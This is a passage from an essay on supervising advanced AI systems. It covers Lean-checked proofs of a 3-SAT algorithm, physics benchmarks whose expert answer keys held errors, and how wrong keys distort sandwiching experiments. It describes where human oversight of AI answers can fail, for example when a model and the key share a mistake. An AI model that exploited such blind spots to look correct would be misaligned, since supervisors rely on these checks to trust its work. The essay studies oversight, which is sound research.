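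With a formal proof, people only have to check "the fine print", as Spencer puts it in *ai solves 50 year old maths problem in one hour*, instead of every step. They still have to make sure that the Lean statement is the one they care about. Szeider did this for the new algorithm in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found the statement correct, though its bound was slightly weaker than the paper's. Szeider also worked out that the algorithm does nothing better than try every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The theorem therefore matters for theory but won't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem.

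Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through every step of a difficult proof as a graduate student. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He also admits he gave up on fully understanding some famous human proofs and relied on their authors and other readers. A Lean check is a better reason to believe a result than that kind of trust.

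A supervisor often needs only good reason to believe that an answer is correct. A beginner can confirm a short mate without knowing how to find one, and Lean can check arguments far too long for a person to follow. Its checks don't become less reliable when the system that wrote the proof becomes more capable. But someone first has to state exactly what counts as success. This can be done for 3-SAT, but nobody knows how to do it for good health advice, so Lean doesn't solve the problem of supervising the fuzzy tasks that Cotra had in mind.

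### When the answer key is wrong

Physics calculations have definite answers but usually no formal proof, so a supervisor has to compare the system's answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A specialist would typically need about a day or less to solve one in their own field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

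Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the specialists' solutions. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in those solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers proved right in all of these cases.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors by AI models on six sets of test problems and attributed 194 to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the models. One grading program had rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the same quantity in the form √6P/18. On one set, correcting the answer key and repairing or removing bad questions raised a model's score from 32.3% to 87.5%, though the two figures cover somewhat different questions.

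This is a problem for sandwiching, because the experts' version is the standard for judging how well the non-experts did. If the experts' answer key is wrong on 4 of 50 questions, a model that answers all 50 correctly would score 92%. It would score 100% if the non-experts' supervision led it to repeat the experts' four mistakes.

The experts still had an advantage over the judges in most chess experiments. They could find their own errors once a conflicting answer prompted them to look again. Disagreement can help supervisors find errors even when they are worse at the calculation, but not when the system and the key share a mistake. Ansari and colleagues mostly reviewed answers originally graded as wrong, so they would have missed wrong answers that matched a wrong key.

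A weaker supervisor might catch some of the models' remaining errors. In one problem, a model correctly found the three numbers 48, 16 and 128, then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, according to Chandra and colleagues, two of the weaker models used formulas for five dimensions, though the problem had four. Someone who couldn't do either calculation could still compare the answer with the question, just as the business owner can tell the lawyer that a contract covers the wrong thing.

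People also still have to choose the questions. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents are poor at switching to a more tractable problem when the original is too hard, and that the new problems agents propose are often about uninteresting details. They base this on their own experience and conversations, not on measurements. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any.
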